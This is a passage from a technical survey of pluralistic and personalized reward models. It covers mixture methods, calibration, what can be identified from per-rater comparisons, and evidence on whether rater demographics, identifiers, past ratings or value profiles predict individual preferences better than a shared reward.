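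Shen and colleagues report that routing performed as well as methods trained with full supervision. But in two of their three training datasets, each hidden group was a set of comparisons based on one quality of the responses, rather than a group of people. The researchers made these sets from responses that had been rated on several qualities, then mixed the sets together. Success on such data shows that a mixture can separate criteria for judging a response. Separating people is harder because one person may apply several criteria and weigh them differently from one question to the next.

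### PAL and people between prototypes

In EM-DPO, a γ of 0.5 means that a rater has an estimated 50% chance of belonging to each of two types. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead allows a person to be halfway between two types. It requires linked comparisons but no rater attributes.

One version gives each person i an ideal point a_i, and a response earns a higher reward the closer it is to that point:

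r_i(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_i)‖², where a_i = w_i1 · p_1 + … + w_iK · p_K.

The function f places responses in a space where distance reflects how different they seem to people. Everyone shares f and the prototypes p_1 to p_K, but each person has their own weights, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. If length were the only feature and the prototypes were 50 and 250 words, someone with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 would like 200 words best. The reward falls on both sides of the ideal length, so it can represent a preference for short summaries without implying that an empty one is best. But learning the ideal length requires comparisons in which some summaries are too short.

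A second version makes the prototypes depend on the prompt and measures similarity by an inner product. Each person's reward is then a weighted sum of K shared rewards, as in LoRe.

Chen and colleagues tested this second version on the simulated preferences for long or short summaries that Li and colleagues had used. With ten comparisons from each new person, PAL predicted 91.6% of new people's choices, close to its 92.8% for people in the training data. Li and colleagues' method, which gives new people a generic embedding, predicted 91.0% of choices for people in the training data but only 55.3% for new people. The test was easy in one respect, because the model had two prototypes and the simulated population had exactly two tastes.

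### Pairwise calibrated rewards

A mixture might contain every important viewpoint and still misrepresent how common each one is. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore require the share of reward functions that prefer a response to match the share of people who do. For reward functions r_1 to r_k with weights α_1 to α_k, the predicted share is

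p̂(y, y′) = Σ α_j · [1 if r_j(x, y) > r_j(x, y′), otherwise 0].

The mixture is well calibrated if the average squared gap between p̂ and the true share is small. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small mixture can achieve this however large the population is, and the intuition comes from opinion polling. If a developer could copy the reward functions of 25 randomly chosen people, the expected squared error for any pair would be at most 1/(4 × 25), or 0.01, so the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points.

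In practice, nobody can observe a person's whole reward function, so Halpern and colleagues fit the mixture to the share of annotators who chose each response. They add one function at a time, fitting each new one to the remaining error and then adjusting all the weights. The method needs several judgements of each pair, so it cannot use datasets that keep only the majority's choice.

Mixtures of eight reward models were trained on each of four datasets. Two to four models were usually enough to beat the best possible single reward that always predicts the majority's choice, and the gains levelled off at around six. That single reward is a weak baseline. If 70% of people prefer A, it predicts 100% and has a squared error of 0.09, while a Bradley-Terry reward can predict 70% and have no error on that pair.

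The definition also counts each reward function as a full vote for the response it scores higher. If every rater is nearly indifferent and picks A 60% of the time, a calibrated mixture must still put 60% of its weight on functions that favour A and 40% on functions that favour B, so it represents each rater's indecision as disagreement between two groups. Halpern and colleagues accept that anonymous choice shares cannot reveal the true mixture, and aim only for a mixture that matches those shares.

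A calibrated mixture may also include reward functions that reflect views almost everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee weakens as disagreement grows. In one of their datasets, 37% of judgements went against the majority, and at that level the bound does not rule out removing more than half of the mixture's weight.

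Matching the preference split on every pair also doesn't guarantee the right shares of first choices. Suppose one population contains equal numbers of people with each of the six possible rankings of A, B and C. In another, half the people rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but B is the favourite of a third of people in the first and of nobody in the second.

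### One comparison per person or two

Chidambaram and colleagues give a short proof that one anonymous comparison per person cannot identify a mixture. Suppose half the population prefers A to B by a reward difference of d, and the other half prefers B by the same amount. The share who choose A is

½ · σ(d) + ½ · σ(−d) = ½,

because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). The answer is the same whether d is 0, so that everyone is indifferent, or so large that the two halves are firmly opposed. If the halves disagree in this way about every question, asking millions more people one question each will not help.

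In *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), Saravanan, Salla and Kota add a third possibility, that people had no preference or wanted to refuse the question but had to pick an answer. As with Shirali and colleagues' paired judgements, asking the same person the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from inconsistency:

disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = τ/2,

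where τ measures lasting differences between people. Detecting people who had no preference requires a further change, such as letting raters abstain.

These explanations call for different responses. Inconsistency is a reason to average more judgements, lasting disagreement may be a reason to personalise, and widespread abstention may be a reason to ask the user what they want. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule that used only anonymous choices picked the right one of these responses about as often as chance. The rule recognised all three cases reliably only when it used both repeated questions and abstentions. The method assumes that a rater's two answers to a repeated question are independent once the rater's type is fixed, so a rater who remembers and repeats their first answer would seem to have a firmer view than they do.

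Two different questions can reveal more than a repeated one. In the following example, people who care about religion are indifferent to length, and those who care about length are indifferent to religion:

| Population | Long faith answer or short secular one? | Short faith answer or long secular one? | One person's two choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half want faith, half want secular | 50% choose faith | 50% choose faith | Both faith or both secular |
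| Half want long, half want short | 50% choose faith | 50% choose faith | One faith and one secular |

Neither question can distinguish the populations if each person answers only one. When the same person answers both, the pattern is obvious.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, turn this idea into a general result. They describe each person by a list of numbers θ, which gives the importance of each feature of a response. A question corresponds to a direction q, the difference between the features of its two responses. The person's answer s is 1 if θ · q is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. If the developer chooses directions evenly at random, then for each person

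average of s · q = c · θ,

where c is a known constant. Averaging over people who each answer one question therefore gives the average θ. With two independent questions per person, the average of s · s′ · q q′ᵀ is c² times the average of θθᵀ, which shows how people's preferences vary. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify not only this variation but the whole distribution of preferences.

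The result depends on strong conditions. Utility must be a weighted sum of known features, and the developer must be able to ask about every direction and have many people to question. Every θ must also have the same length, which in effect assumes that everyone has equally strong preferences overall. This last assumption explains why one comparison per person can reveal average utility here but not in the grant example, where poor students have more at stake.

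Ge and colleagues also show that one question per person is enough if people say whether they strongly prefer a response, for almost any fixed threshold of "strongly". The developer must then control the size of the difference between the responses as well as its direction. Chidambaram and colleagues recommend asking each person to choose among three responses. They apply a theorem from econometrics showing that one such choice per person identifies the distribution if rewards are linear and the options are varied enough. In the earlier example with six rankings, a third option helps because the two populations give identical results in pairwise comparisons but differ in how many people choose B when all three options are offered.

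Many developers would not need to ask raters for anything more. Raters in PRISM and Community Alignment typically made far more than two comparisons, so keeping an arbitrary code for each rater is enough to link that rater's comparisons. HH-RLHF does not include such codes, so developers using it cannot tell which comparisons came from the same rater.

### Choosing a component when the model is in use

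A mixture says nothing about which reward should govern a particular reply, so each method needs a further rule:

| Method | What decides for a new user |
|---|---|
| MiCRo | The prompt, or the prompt with the user's instructions, attributes or history |
| PAL | A few comparisons by the user, or the average of known users |
| Pairwise calibrated rewards | A preference the user declares, a random draw by weight, or a reply that combines several answers |
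| EM-DPO | One policy that limits the largest regret of any type |

If the weights depend only on the prompt, two students who ask the same question about college get the same weights, whatever their incomes, so the mixture is an aggregation rule. Drawing a reward at random from the mixture lets minority views shape some replies, but it may give a poor student the reply meant for a rich one.

A system that adapts to the user can still sort people by group, even without rater labels. Suppose 40% of raters are religious, and an algorithm finds a component that describes 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. About 84% of the people in that component are religious. Assigning a user to it after three choices therefore amounts to a fairly accurate guess about whether they are religious, even though the data contains no religion labels. The other 16% of people in the component are not religious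 but will receive answers suited to believers.

Components need not match raters' religion, country or age group. They may reflect a taste for short answers, or a difference in how raters read their instructions. A developer with no information about the raters cannot tell which of these the algorithm has found. Reading the responses that each component favours may suggest an answer, but to check whether a component matches one of these attributes, the developer must know that attribute for at least a sample of raters.

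## Which facts about a rater predict their judgements

The information available about a rater limits how well a rater-conditioned reward can predict their judgements. Researchers have compared four kinds of information: recorded attributes such as age and gender, an arbitrary identifier, the rater's earlier judgements, and a written profile of the rater's values. Most of these comparisons use ratings of single texts, for example for toxicity or safety, rather than choices between two responses, so some of the findings don't apply directly to reward models.

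### Group averages and individual predictions

Two groups can differ on average while group membership reveals little about any one member. Suppose the groups are the same size, each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the two averages are d standard deviations apart. Group membership then accounts for a share

η² = d² / (d² + 4)

of the variance between people. Guessing each person's score from their group's average, instead of the overall average, reduces the typical error by 1 − √(1 − η²).

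| Gap between averages (d) | Variance explained (η²) | Reduction in typical error | Chance that a random member of the higher group outscores one of the lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 3.0% | 64% |
| 1 | 20% | 11% | 76% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 92% |

A large study can easily detect even the smallest of these gaps. With 700 people in each group, a gap of 0.27 is about five times its standard error. A researcher could therefore be almost certain that the groups differ and still be unable to say much about an individual.

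The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average behaviour explains the behaviour of its members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters' demographics help a model that already predicts individual raters' labels for toxic content. Adding a layer to the model for each demographic group did not significantly improve its predictions.

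### Attributes that act as identifiers

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test with a larger model. The test combined five datasets in which people rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations (from the smaller part of DICES) and the sentiment of tweets. Altogether, 2,614 raters, all in the United States, gave about 147,000 ratings to 21,632 texts. The data include each rater's age, gender, race and education.

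They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict the rating that a particular person gave a text. One version received only the text. The others also received the rater's four attributes, an arbitrary identifier such as "unique identifier 72", or both. They trained each version 30 times and measured its performance by macro-averaged F1, a score that falls with both false alarms and misses and weights rare and common ratings equally.

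When the test texts were new but the raters had appeared in the training data, attributes improved the predictions slightly on all five tasks. Identifiers improved them much more, and adding attributes to identifiers made no substantial difference.

A second test used new raters, but the texts could have appeared in training. Adding rater attributes gave almost no improvement over using the text alone. Identifiers could not help, because the model had never seen the new raters' ID numbers. But attributes should have helped if the model had learned, for instance, how older people tend to rate.

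Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using attributes to recognise individual people. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those attributes identify her as precisely as an ID number would. Among the familiar raters, they compared those with a unique combination of attributes to those with one of the most common combinations. The largest gains were for raters with unique combinations, and there was no consistent or substantial gain for the others. A model that had learned how groups judge should have improved for the common combinations too.

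A rater-conditioned reward model may predict new comparisons by the same raters better when it is given their attributes, but this improvement may disappear for users, who are seldom raters. Before relying on the model to adapt to users of different ages or genders, a developer needs to test it on people whose judgements were not used in training.

On texts that raters disagreed about, the version of the model with identifiers also came closest to predicting the actual distribution of ratings. The study did not include attributes such as country or political leaning, which might work better for new raters.

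### Why studies disagree about demographics

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while identifiers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. This result conflicts with the one Orlikowski and colleagues reported the same year. Both teams used toxicity ratings collected by Deepak Kumar and colleagues, so different data cannot explain the conflict.

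The number of ratings per person may explain why identifiers failed in one study and succeeded in another. Raters in Kumar's collection typically judged about 20 comments each, while the averages in the 2025 study's five datasets ranged from 41 to 347. Twenty ratings may be too few for a model to learn how a rater judges from an identifier alone, whereas attributes let it combine evidence from many raters who share them.

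Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, offer a similar explanation for the 2023 result that demographics did not help. The 2023 model had a separate output layer for each rater, which is hard to train on so few labels, and it grouped raters by only one attribute at a time.

Zhang and Çöltekin combine all of a rater's recorded attributes, including political ideology and sexuality, into one vector. Training moves two raters' vectors closer together when they give a text the same label, and further apart when they disagree. Their model reached an F1 of 0.725 on hate speech, compared with 0.608 for a model with a separate output layer for each rater. On Kumar's toxicity data, the scores were 0.645 and 0.543.

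The advantage of adding rater attributes to the text depends heavily on how the model represents the text. In the main hate speech results, a text-only model trained on majority labels scored 0.415. With two other standard text encoders, the text-only model scored about 0.70, within 0.01 of the model with attributes. The advantage on toxicity was more robust, at 0.03 to 0.04 with those encoders.

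Nearly all the raters in the hate speech test also appeared in the training data. The model used more attributes than the four in the 2025 study, so many raters may have had unique combinations, and the attributes could again have acted as identifiers. Zhang and Çöltekin also found that raters with similar vectors shared a level of education more than two and a half times as often as expected by chance. But the model calculates the vectors from the attributes, so some clustering would appear even if education were unrelated to raters' judgements.

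*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks et al., 2025) provides stronger evidence that demographics help predict judgements. The paper's model contains several small networks, called experts, and uses two or three for each prediction. It selects them using the text, an embedding for the rater and embeddings for the rater's attributes, so raters from similar backgrounds can share experts.

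On Kumar's data, which include 17,172 raters, this model had a lower average error than every other model tested, in every demographic group. It also did well on two other datasets with a lot of disagreement, one of offensiveness ratings and one of ratings of doctor-patient communication. On DICES, where rater attributes had little relation to ratings, a fine-tuned Llama model did better.

The model is given each rater's identity as well as their attributes, so its success does not show how much the attributes contribute. In four of the five datasets, between 85% and 92% of raters appeared in both training and test data. The toxicity result is better evidence that attributes help, because the overlap there was only 40% and rater identity would have helped less. Attributes may therefore be useful when a dataset has thousands of raters and only a few judgements from each.

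### Past judgements and value profiles

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares demographics, past ratings and value profiles as predictors of a person's ratings. A language model writes the value profile from some of the person's ratings, in phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model then predicts the person's other ratings, using the profile as its only information about the person.

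The researchers measured how much usable information each source contains:

information = average of [log p(rating | text, information about the rater) − log p(rating | text)]

They trained one model with the information and one without it, then compared the probabilities the two models gave to the actual ratings. If the information raises the probability of a person's actual rating from 50% to 60%, that rating contributes log(0.6/0.5), about 0.18, to the average. If the information is useless, the average is about zero. All the test ratings came from people who were not in the training data, so a model could not score well by recognising familiar raters.

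On the four largest datasets, past ratings contained the most information, and value profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of it. In most datasets, demographics gave only a small, statistically insignificant improvement. The exception was OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion survey answers, where demographics were more informative than value profiles. These demographics included political affiliation, which is closely related to many of the opinions in the survey. Combining value profiles with demographics generally worked best.

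Sorensen and colleagues also looked for a small set of profiles that could replace individual ones. They chose two, four or eight profiles from 100 candidates and assigned each person to the profile that best predicted their ratings. Two profiles kept 60% of the information in DICES and 51% in OpinionQA. In both datasets, eight worked about as well as giving each person their own profile.

These clusters predicted ratings better than grouping people by the most informative single attribute, even when there were no more clusters than demographic groups. In OpinionQA, the clusters largely matched political ideology, and one consisted almost entirely of conservatives. In DICES, they cut across every demographic group and mainly reflected how sensitive people were to toxic language. Whether a learned cluster matches a familiar social group therefore depends on what people are judging.

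Past ratings may be less useful in practice than these results suggest. DICES raters gave about 400 ratings each, which few users would do, and the system could use anywhere from two to nearly all of them to describe a rater. The quality of the model that writes the profiles also matters, since profiles from two smaller models did not significantly improve predictions on DICES.

Users can read and correct a value profile, unlike an identifier or an embedding. They may need to correct it because different values can lead to the same ratings, so the model can infer the wrong ones.

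Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, tested whether information that people reveal about themselves online helps predict their judgements. They studied a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They predicted individual commenters' verdicts using up to five of each person's other comments on the forum. They sorted comments by the kind of personal information they contained.

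| Comments given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| About relationships | 56.0 |
| About experiences | 56.1 |
| About attitudes | 57.4 |
| About demographics | 58.6 |
| Five chosen at random | 58.1 |
| The five most similar to the new conflict | 62.6 |

Demographics were the most useful of the four types, but barely better than five random comments. The demographic comments also contained more than attributes. In one, a person says they are an omnivore but make food for themselves that happens to be vegan, a detail that a survey of age and gender would not record.

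Comments similar to the new conflict predicted judgements best, and 75% of them fitted none of the four types. They came from the same forum, so many were probably verdicts on other people's conflicts. The result is therefore consistent with Sorensen and colleagues' finding that past judgements are especially informative.

### Adding attributes to a prompt

A developer with no training data about raters can describe a person in a prompt and ask a language model how that person would respond. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested this method with every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement with human ratings mainly by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

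When attributes helped, the best prompts usually contained one to three of them, and a prompt with every attribute was never the best. On toxicity, for example, giving the Mistral model a person's LGBTQ status and political affiliation raised kappa from 0.276 to 0.323. On politeness, adding race lowered kappa from 0.349 to 0.252 for Llama and from 0.244 to 0.101 for DeepSeek.

The search somewhat favours short lists. With eight attributes, there are 56 ways to choose three but only one way to include all eight, so groups of three have more chances to produce a high score by luck. This does not explain why adding a single attribute sometimes reduced agreement so much.

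Attributes strongly related to human ratings did not reliably improve a model's agreement with people. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested this for each of the 25 pairs of model and task and found no significant correlation. A prompted model relies on associations it already has, which may be wrong for the task. Training on raters' judgements can correct those associations, which may be why Sorensen and colleagues' trained models predicted better with all the demographics than with any single one.

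### Differences in how people use a scale

Some of what past ratings reveal is only how generously a person scores. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts a reward model's output for each rater without retraining the model. For rater j, the predicted score is

α_j · r(x, y) + β_j,

where r is the shared reward, the slope α_j reflects how strongly the rater's scores respond to it, and the offset β_j reflects how high or low the rater scores in general.

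With few ratings, a rater's own estimates are unreliable, so Raj pulls them towards the population average:

adjusted estimate = ω · own estimate + (1 − ω) · population average, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the variance of this rater's estimate due to limited data. Raj's figures for PRISM imply a weight of about 0.51 on a rater's own offset after five ratings, and about 0.91 after fifty. So if a rater's first five scores average 20 points above what a typical rater would be expected to give, the method raises its predictions for that rater by only about 10 points.

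Adjusting the slope and offset for each person reduced the typical error on PRISM's 100-point scale from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or by 8.58%, compared with using the same slope and offset for everyone. Adjusting only the offset reduced it by 7.46%, so most of the benefit came from knowing whether a person tends to give high or low scores. When Raj tested the method on whole conversations left out of the fitting, the reduction was 5.88%. The method needs at least five ratings per person, and with about three it did worse than no personal adjustment.

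A personal adjustment with a positive slope and an offset keeps the responses in the same order, so it cannot change which one a person is predicted to prefer. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after adjustment, and the share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% with or without the adjustments.

Raj also tested whether demographics could replace these individual adjustments. He compared raters' slopes and offsets across groups defined by age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After correcting for the number of tests, only the relationship between gender and offsets remained significant, with gender explaining 1.8% of the variance. For two equally sized groups with bell-shaped distributions, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations, or roughly 3 points on PRISM's scale. Knowing a rater's gender would reduce the error in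 predicting their offset by less than 1%.

This result is weak evidence about whether demographics predict people's values, because a religious rater and a secular one might use the scale in the same way and still prefer opposite answers about bereavement.

A person's past toxicity ratings show how readily they call anything toxic, which helps predict their next rating. But when the same person compares two responses, a tendency to score harshly lowers both scores equally, so it doesn't affect which one they prefer. Studies of ratings therefore probably overstate how much a rater identifier or a value profile would improve a reward model trained on comparisons.

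### Attributes whose effect depends on the text

An attribute can help predict comparisons only if its effect differs between the two responses. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for such effects in four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language. Their statistical model includes an intercept for each text and one for each rater, which represents that person's general tendency to give high or low ratings.

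The rater intercepts matter because one person's ratings are not independent of each other. The offensiveness data contain 13,036 ratings from only 262 people, and treating those ratings as independent overstates the evidence that groups differ. An earlier analysis without rater intercepts found demographic differences in these ratings. With the intercepts, Maurer and colleagues found no clear effect of any attribute on its own, either in these ratings or in one of the hate speech datasets.

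Some combinations of rater attributes did predict ratings. In the hate speech data, older conservatives tended to give lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An analysis of age alone could miss this pattern because the two effects are opposite. But the combined effect of age and politics still raises or lowers all of a person's ratings, so it would cancel when that person compares two texts.

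Another effect would not cancel out when a rater compares two responses. The number of hateful words in a Reddit comment affected older raters' offensiveness ratings more than younger raters' ratings. A reward model could use this to predict that an older person will object more strongly than a younger one to the cruder of two responses. Maurer and colleagues used a method that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so they may have missed weaker effects of the same kind.

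One study tested whether links between raters' attributes and their judgements hold for new people. It randomly split the 4,309 raters of an international toxicity dataset into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, even though the instructions and texts were the same.

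## Whether personal rewards beat a shared reward

A personal reward, meaning a rater-conditioned reward that adapts to individuals, needs more data and computation than a pooled reward shared by everyone, so it is worth using only if it predicts people's choices better. It easily does when researchers simulate users with opposite tastes. With real users, personal rewards have often failed to beat a well-trained shared reward. The clearest exception comes from test sets that researchers had filtered to keep comparisons that raters disagreed on.

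### Room for personalization

Dong and colleagues use the term "room for personalization" for the most that personal rewards could add:

room = c − a

The shared reward predicts people's choices with accuracy a, and c is the highest accuracy any prediction can reach, given that people choose inconsistently. If a is 70% and c is 85%, a personal reward can be at most 15 points more accurate than the shared one.

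Asking people the same question twice gives a rough estimate of c. If raters repeat their answer on a share s of questions, and the two answers are independent, the ceiling lies between s and (1 + √(2s − 1))/2. For the 25% inconsistency rate mentioned earlier, the range is 75% to 85%. The lower figure applies if raters are certain about some questions and guess on the rest, and the higher one applies if they are equally unsure about every question.

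Part of the room has nothing to do with disagreement. A shared reward makes the same prediction for everyone, so the best it can do is to predict the majority's choice every time. If m is the accuracy of that strategy, then

c − a = (c − m) + (m − a).

Only the first part requires personalization. A better shared reward could close the second.

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets with different levels of disagreement. In P-SOUPS, simulated users have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models in place of users. TL;DR contains human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers used those from its five most active raters. The table shows accuracy with the largest training sets.

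| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 8 simulated | 5 human |
| Comparisons on which users disagreed | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| How often each user agreed with the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Accuracy of a shared reward | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Accuracy of a separate reward for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Accuracy of a learned embedding for each user | 86% | 88% | 68% |

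The learned embeddings, which follow Li and colleagues' design, did best on all three datasets. They beat separate rewards by up to 6 points, and on P-SOUPS they scored 36 points higher than a model that received only the user's identifier in its prompt. But they needed plenty of data. With 1,000 training examples from P-SOUPS, separate rewards reached 74% and the embeddings only 55%.

On P-SOUPS, no shared reward could do much better than chance, because the majority's choice matches each user's only 51% to 59% of the time. On TL;DR, always predicting the majority's choice would be right 81% to 87% of the time, so if human consistency is at most about 90%, personal rewards could improve on that by at most 3 to 9 points. The shared reward was about 20 points below the majority's choice, a gap that a better shared reward could in principle close.

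Average accuracy also doesn't show how well each method works for people with unusual preferences. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared reward predicted 35% of this user's choices, worse than chance. A separate reward predicted 71%, and the learned embedding 57%. Group preference optimisation, which trains a small network on many users to predict choices from a few examples, reached 81% for this user but fell below 50% for two others.

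The same method adapted best to new PersonalLLM users. With 30 comparisons from each user, it predicted 83% of their choices, compared with 74% for the shared reward and 85% for separate rewards trained on full datasets. Fine-tuning the shared reward on a new user's comparisons did not help, even with 300 comparisons. These users were also simulated, and each user's choices were always consistent.

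### The personalization tax

Personalization might also damage abilities that every user needs. Dong and colleagues call this the personalization tax, and report losses of up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. They started from a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether reward models prefer good answers to bad ones. They then trained it further on each dataset. After training on P-SOUPS, the scores were:

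| | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Shared reward | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate reward for each user | 82% | 77% | 76% |

The shared reward lost more than the separate rewards on all three tests, and the same was true on PersonalLLM. On TL;DR, the separate rewards lost nothing. So the damage seems to come from further training on narrow or contradictory data, and "personalization tax" is a misleading name for it. The tests also don't measure a risk specific to personal rewards, that someone who likes unsafe answers could teach the model to prefer them.

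### Separating shared from personal preferences

The most direct test with real raters comes from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They start from LoRe's shared reward functions and split each person's weights on them in two:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

The vector e(x, y) is an existing reward model's representation of the response, and the columns of V are the shared reward functions. The weights w̄ are the same for all users, and δ_u is user u's deviation from them. Weights can be negative, so one user can dislike what another likes. Setting every δ_u to zero gives all users the same reward, and the resulting change in accuracy measures what the personal terms contribute.

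The researchers fitted the model to 200 users from Community Alignment, keeping only English comparisons and users with at least 50 usable pairs (the median user had 225). The existing reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and the fitted model predicted 67.0%. The personal terms contributed −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, so the whole improvement came from the shared part. On PRISM, with 1,029 users, a person's own fitted reward predicted their choices no better than that of another user chosen at random.

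The method penalises large personal terms, which could have suppressed real differences. But Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths on Community Alignment, including zero, and the personal terms' contribution stayed within the noise at every one. The 37 users with at least 250 pairs didn't benefit either. For 60 new users, they kept the shared part fixed and fitted only the personal term, δ_u. This lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.4% with five comparisons per user, and with 50 it was still slightly worse than using no personal term.

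A null result could also mean that the method cannot detect personal preferences, so the researchers tested it on users whose preferences they had set themselves. In one control, 60 simulated users with different tastes judged the same responses. A shared reward predicted 52% of their choices, and personal rewards predicted 91%. In another, the researchers took PRISM's real pairs of responses, removed any existing preference along one direction, and gave two groups of users opposite preferences along it. With only 15 comparisons per user, personal rewards predicted 88% of choices, and a shared reward predicted 57%. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a difference of this kind.

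The planted difference, however, was large and simple. It divided users into two opposed camps, and even the weakest version shifted each pair by half the typical distance between two responses. Real differences may be smaller or depend on the topic. The existing reward model may also have discarded the features on which people differ, since developers train such models to predict what people in general prefer. Restricting Community Alignment to English removed about two thirds of its comparisons, and probably much of the disagreement between countries. An average near zero could also hide gains for a few people with unusual tastes if losses for others offset them. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their result concerns what this method can recover, and that the data may still contain individual preferences.

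While preparing LoRe as a baseline, Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in its published code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected responses. A model could therefore identify the chosen response by punctuation alone. After they corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly level with the reward model it started from. Eldagla and colleagues say that LoRe's developers privately confirmed that the bug had affected their published accuracies. LoRe's idea of shared directions may still be sound, but those accuracies are no longer evidence for it.

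In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a wider range of methods. On PRISM, they adapted seven kinds of personal reward, including LoRe and Poddar and colleagues' latent-variable model, to new users. A shared reward predicted 64.5% of these users' choices, and the best personal reward predicted 62.7%. On a dataset of summaries where users had one of two opposite tastes in style, the best personal reward did better, predicting 87.0% of choices compared with 73.7% for the shared one.

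### Contested questions from real users

Two systems that describe a user's preferences in words have done better with real users. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes reasons for a user's past choices, keeps the reasoning that best predicts the user's other choices, and turns it into a short persona. The persona and a few informative examples then go into the prompt of a reward model or of a general language model acting as a judge.

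To test this, the researchers built PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to their own questions. They kept users with at least five comparisons, then used GPT-4o mini to remove questions on which reasonable people would be unlikely to disagree. They also dropped every comparison where five language models all predicted the user's choice correctly or all incorrectly.

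SynthesizeMe clearly improved a 70-billion-parameter language-model judge that had not been trained on these datasets, raising its accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. But a shared reward model trained on the same sources reached 71.5% and 63.5% without any information about the user. Adding personas raised those figures by less than a point, well within the margin of error. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for judges without such training.

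Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, went further. Their reward model reads three of a user's past choices, writes a persona for the question at hand, draws up weighted criteria and scores each response against them. It can repeat this process several times and average the scores, including scores based on the preferences of similar users. They compared it with other methods on PersonalRewardBench, using models with 8 billion parameters:

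| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Three earlier kinds of personal reward | 57–58% | 57–58% |
| Shared reward | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Shared reward with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 scorings | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The earlier personal rewards were at a disadvantage because the shared reward was trained on the unfiltered data. This follows the procedure of Ryan and colleagues, who used the unfiltered data because a shared reward doesn't need several past choices from each person. P-GenRM has a different advantage because, unlike the shared reward, it generates written reasoning before scoring. Testing a version that generates the same kind of reasoning without the user's history would show how much of the gain comes from that history.

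Some of P-GenRM's gain over the shared reward probably comes from the user's own past choices. When P-GenRM used only the preferences of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 60% with one past choice from the user, 65% with two and 73% with three. With one or two, P-GenRM did worse than the shared reward.

P-GenRM's accuracy was also more even across users. Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM's comparisons into clusters by inferred preference and weighted every cluster equally, regardless of size. P-GenRM scored 65.2%, almost the same as its ordinary average. The accuracy of a much larger shared reward model fell from 63.4% to 60.6% under equal weighting, which suggests that it was less accurate on the smaller clusters. The clusters come from P-GenRM's own descriptions of users, though, so they may not match any group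 that people would recognise.

### What filtering changes

PersonalRewardBench measures performance on the comparisons where personalization is most likely to help. Suppose nearly everyone prefers the same answer in 80% of comparisons, and personal information doesn't improve on a shared reward's accuracy there. On the other 20%, personal information raises accuracy from 50% to 65%. The gain is then 15 points on a benchmark limited to that 20%, but 3 points on the full dataset.

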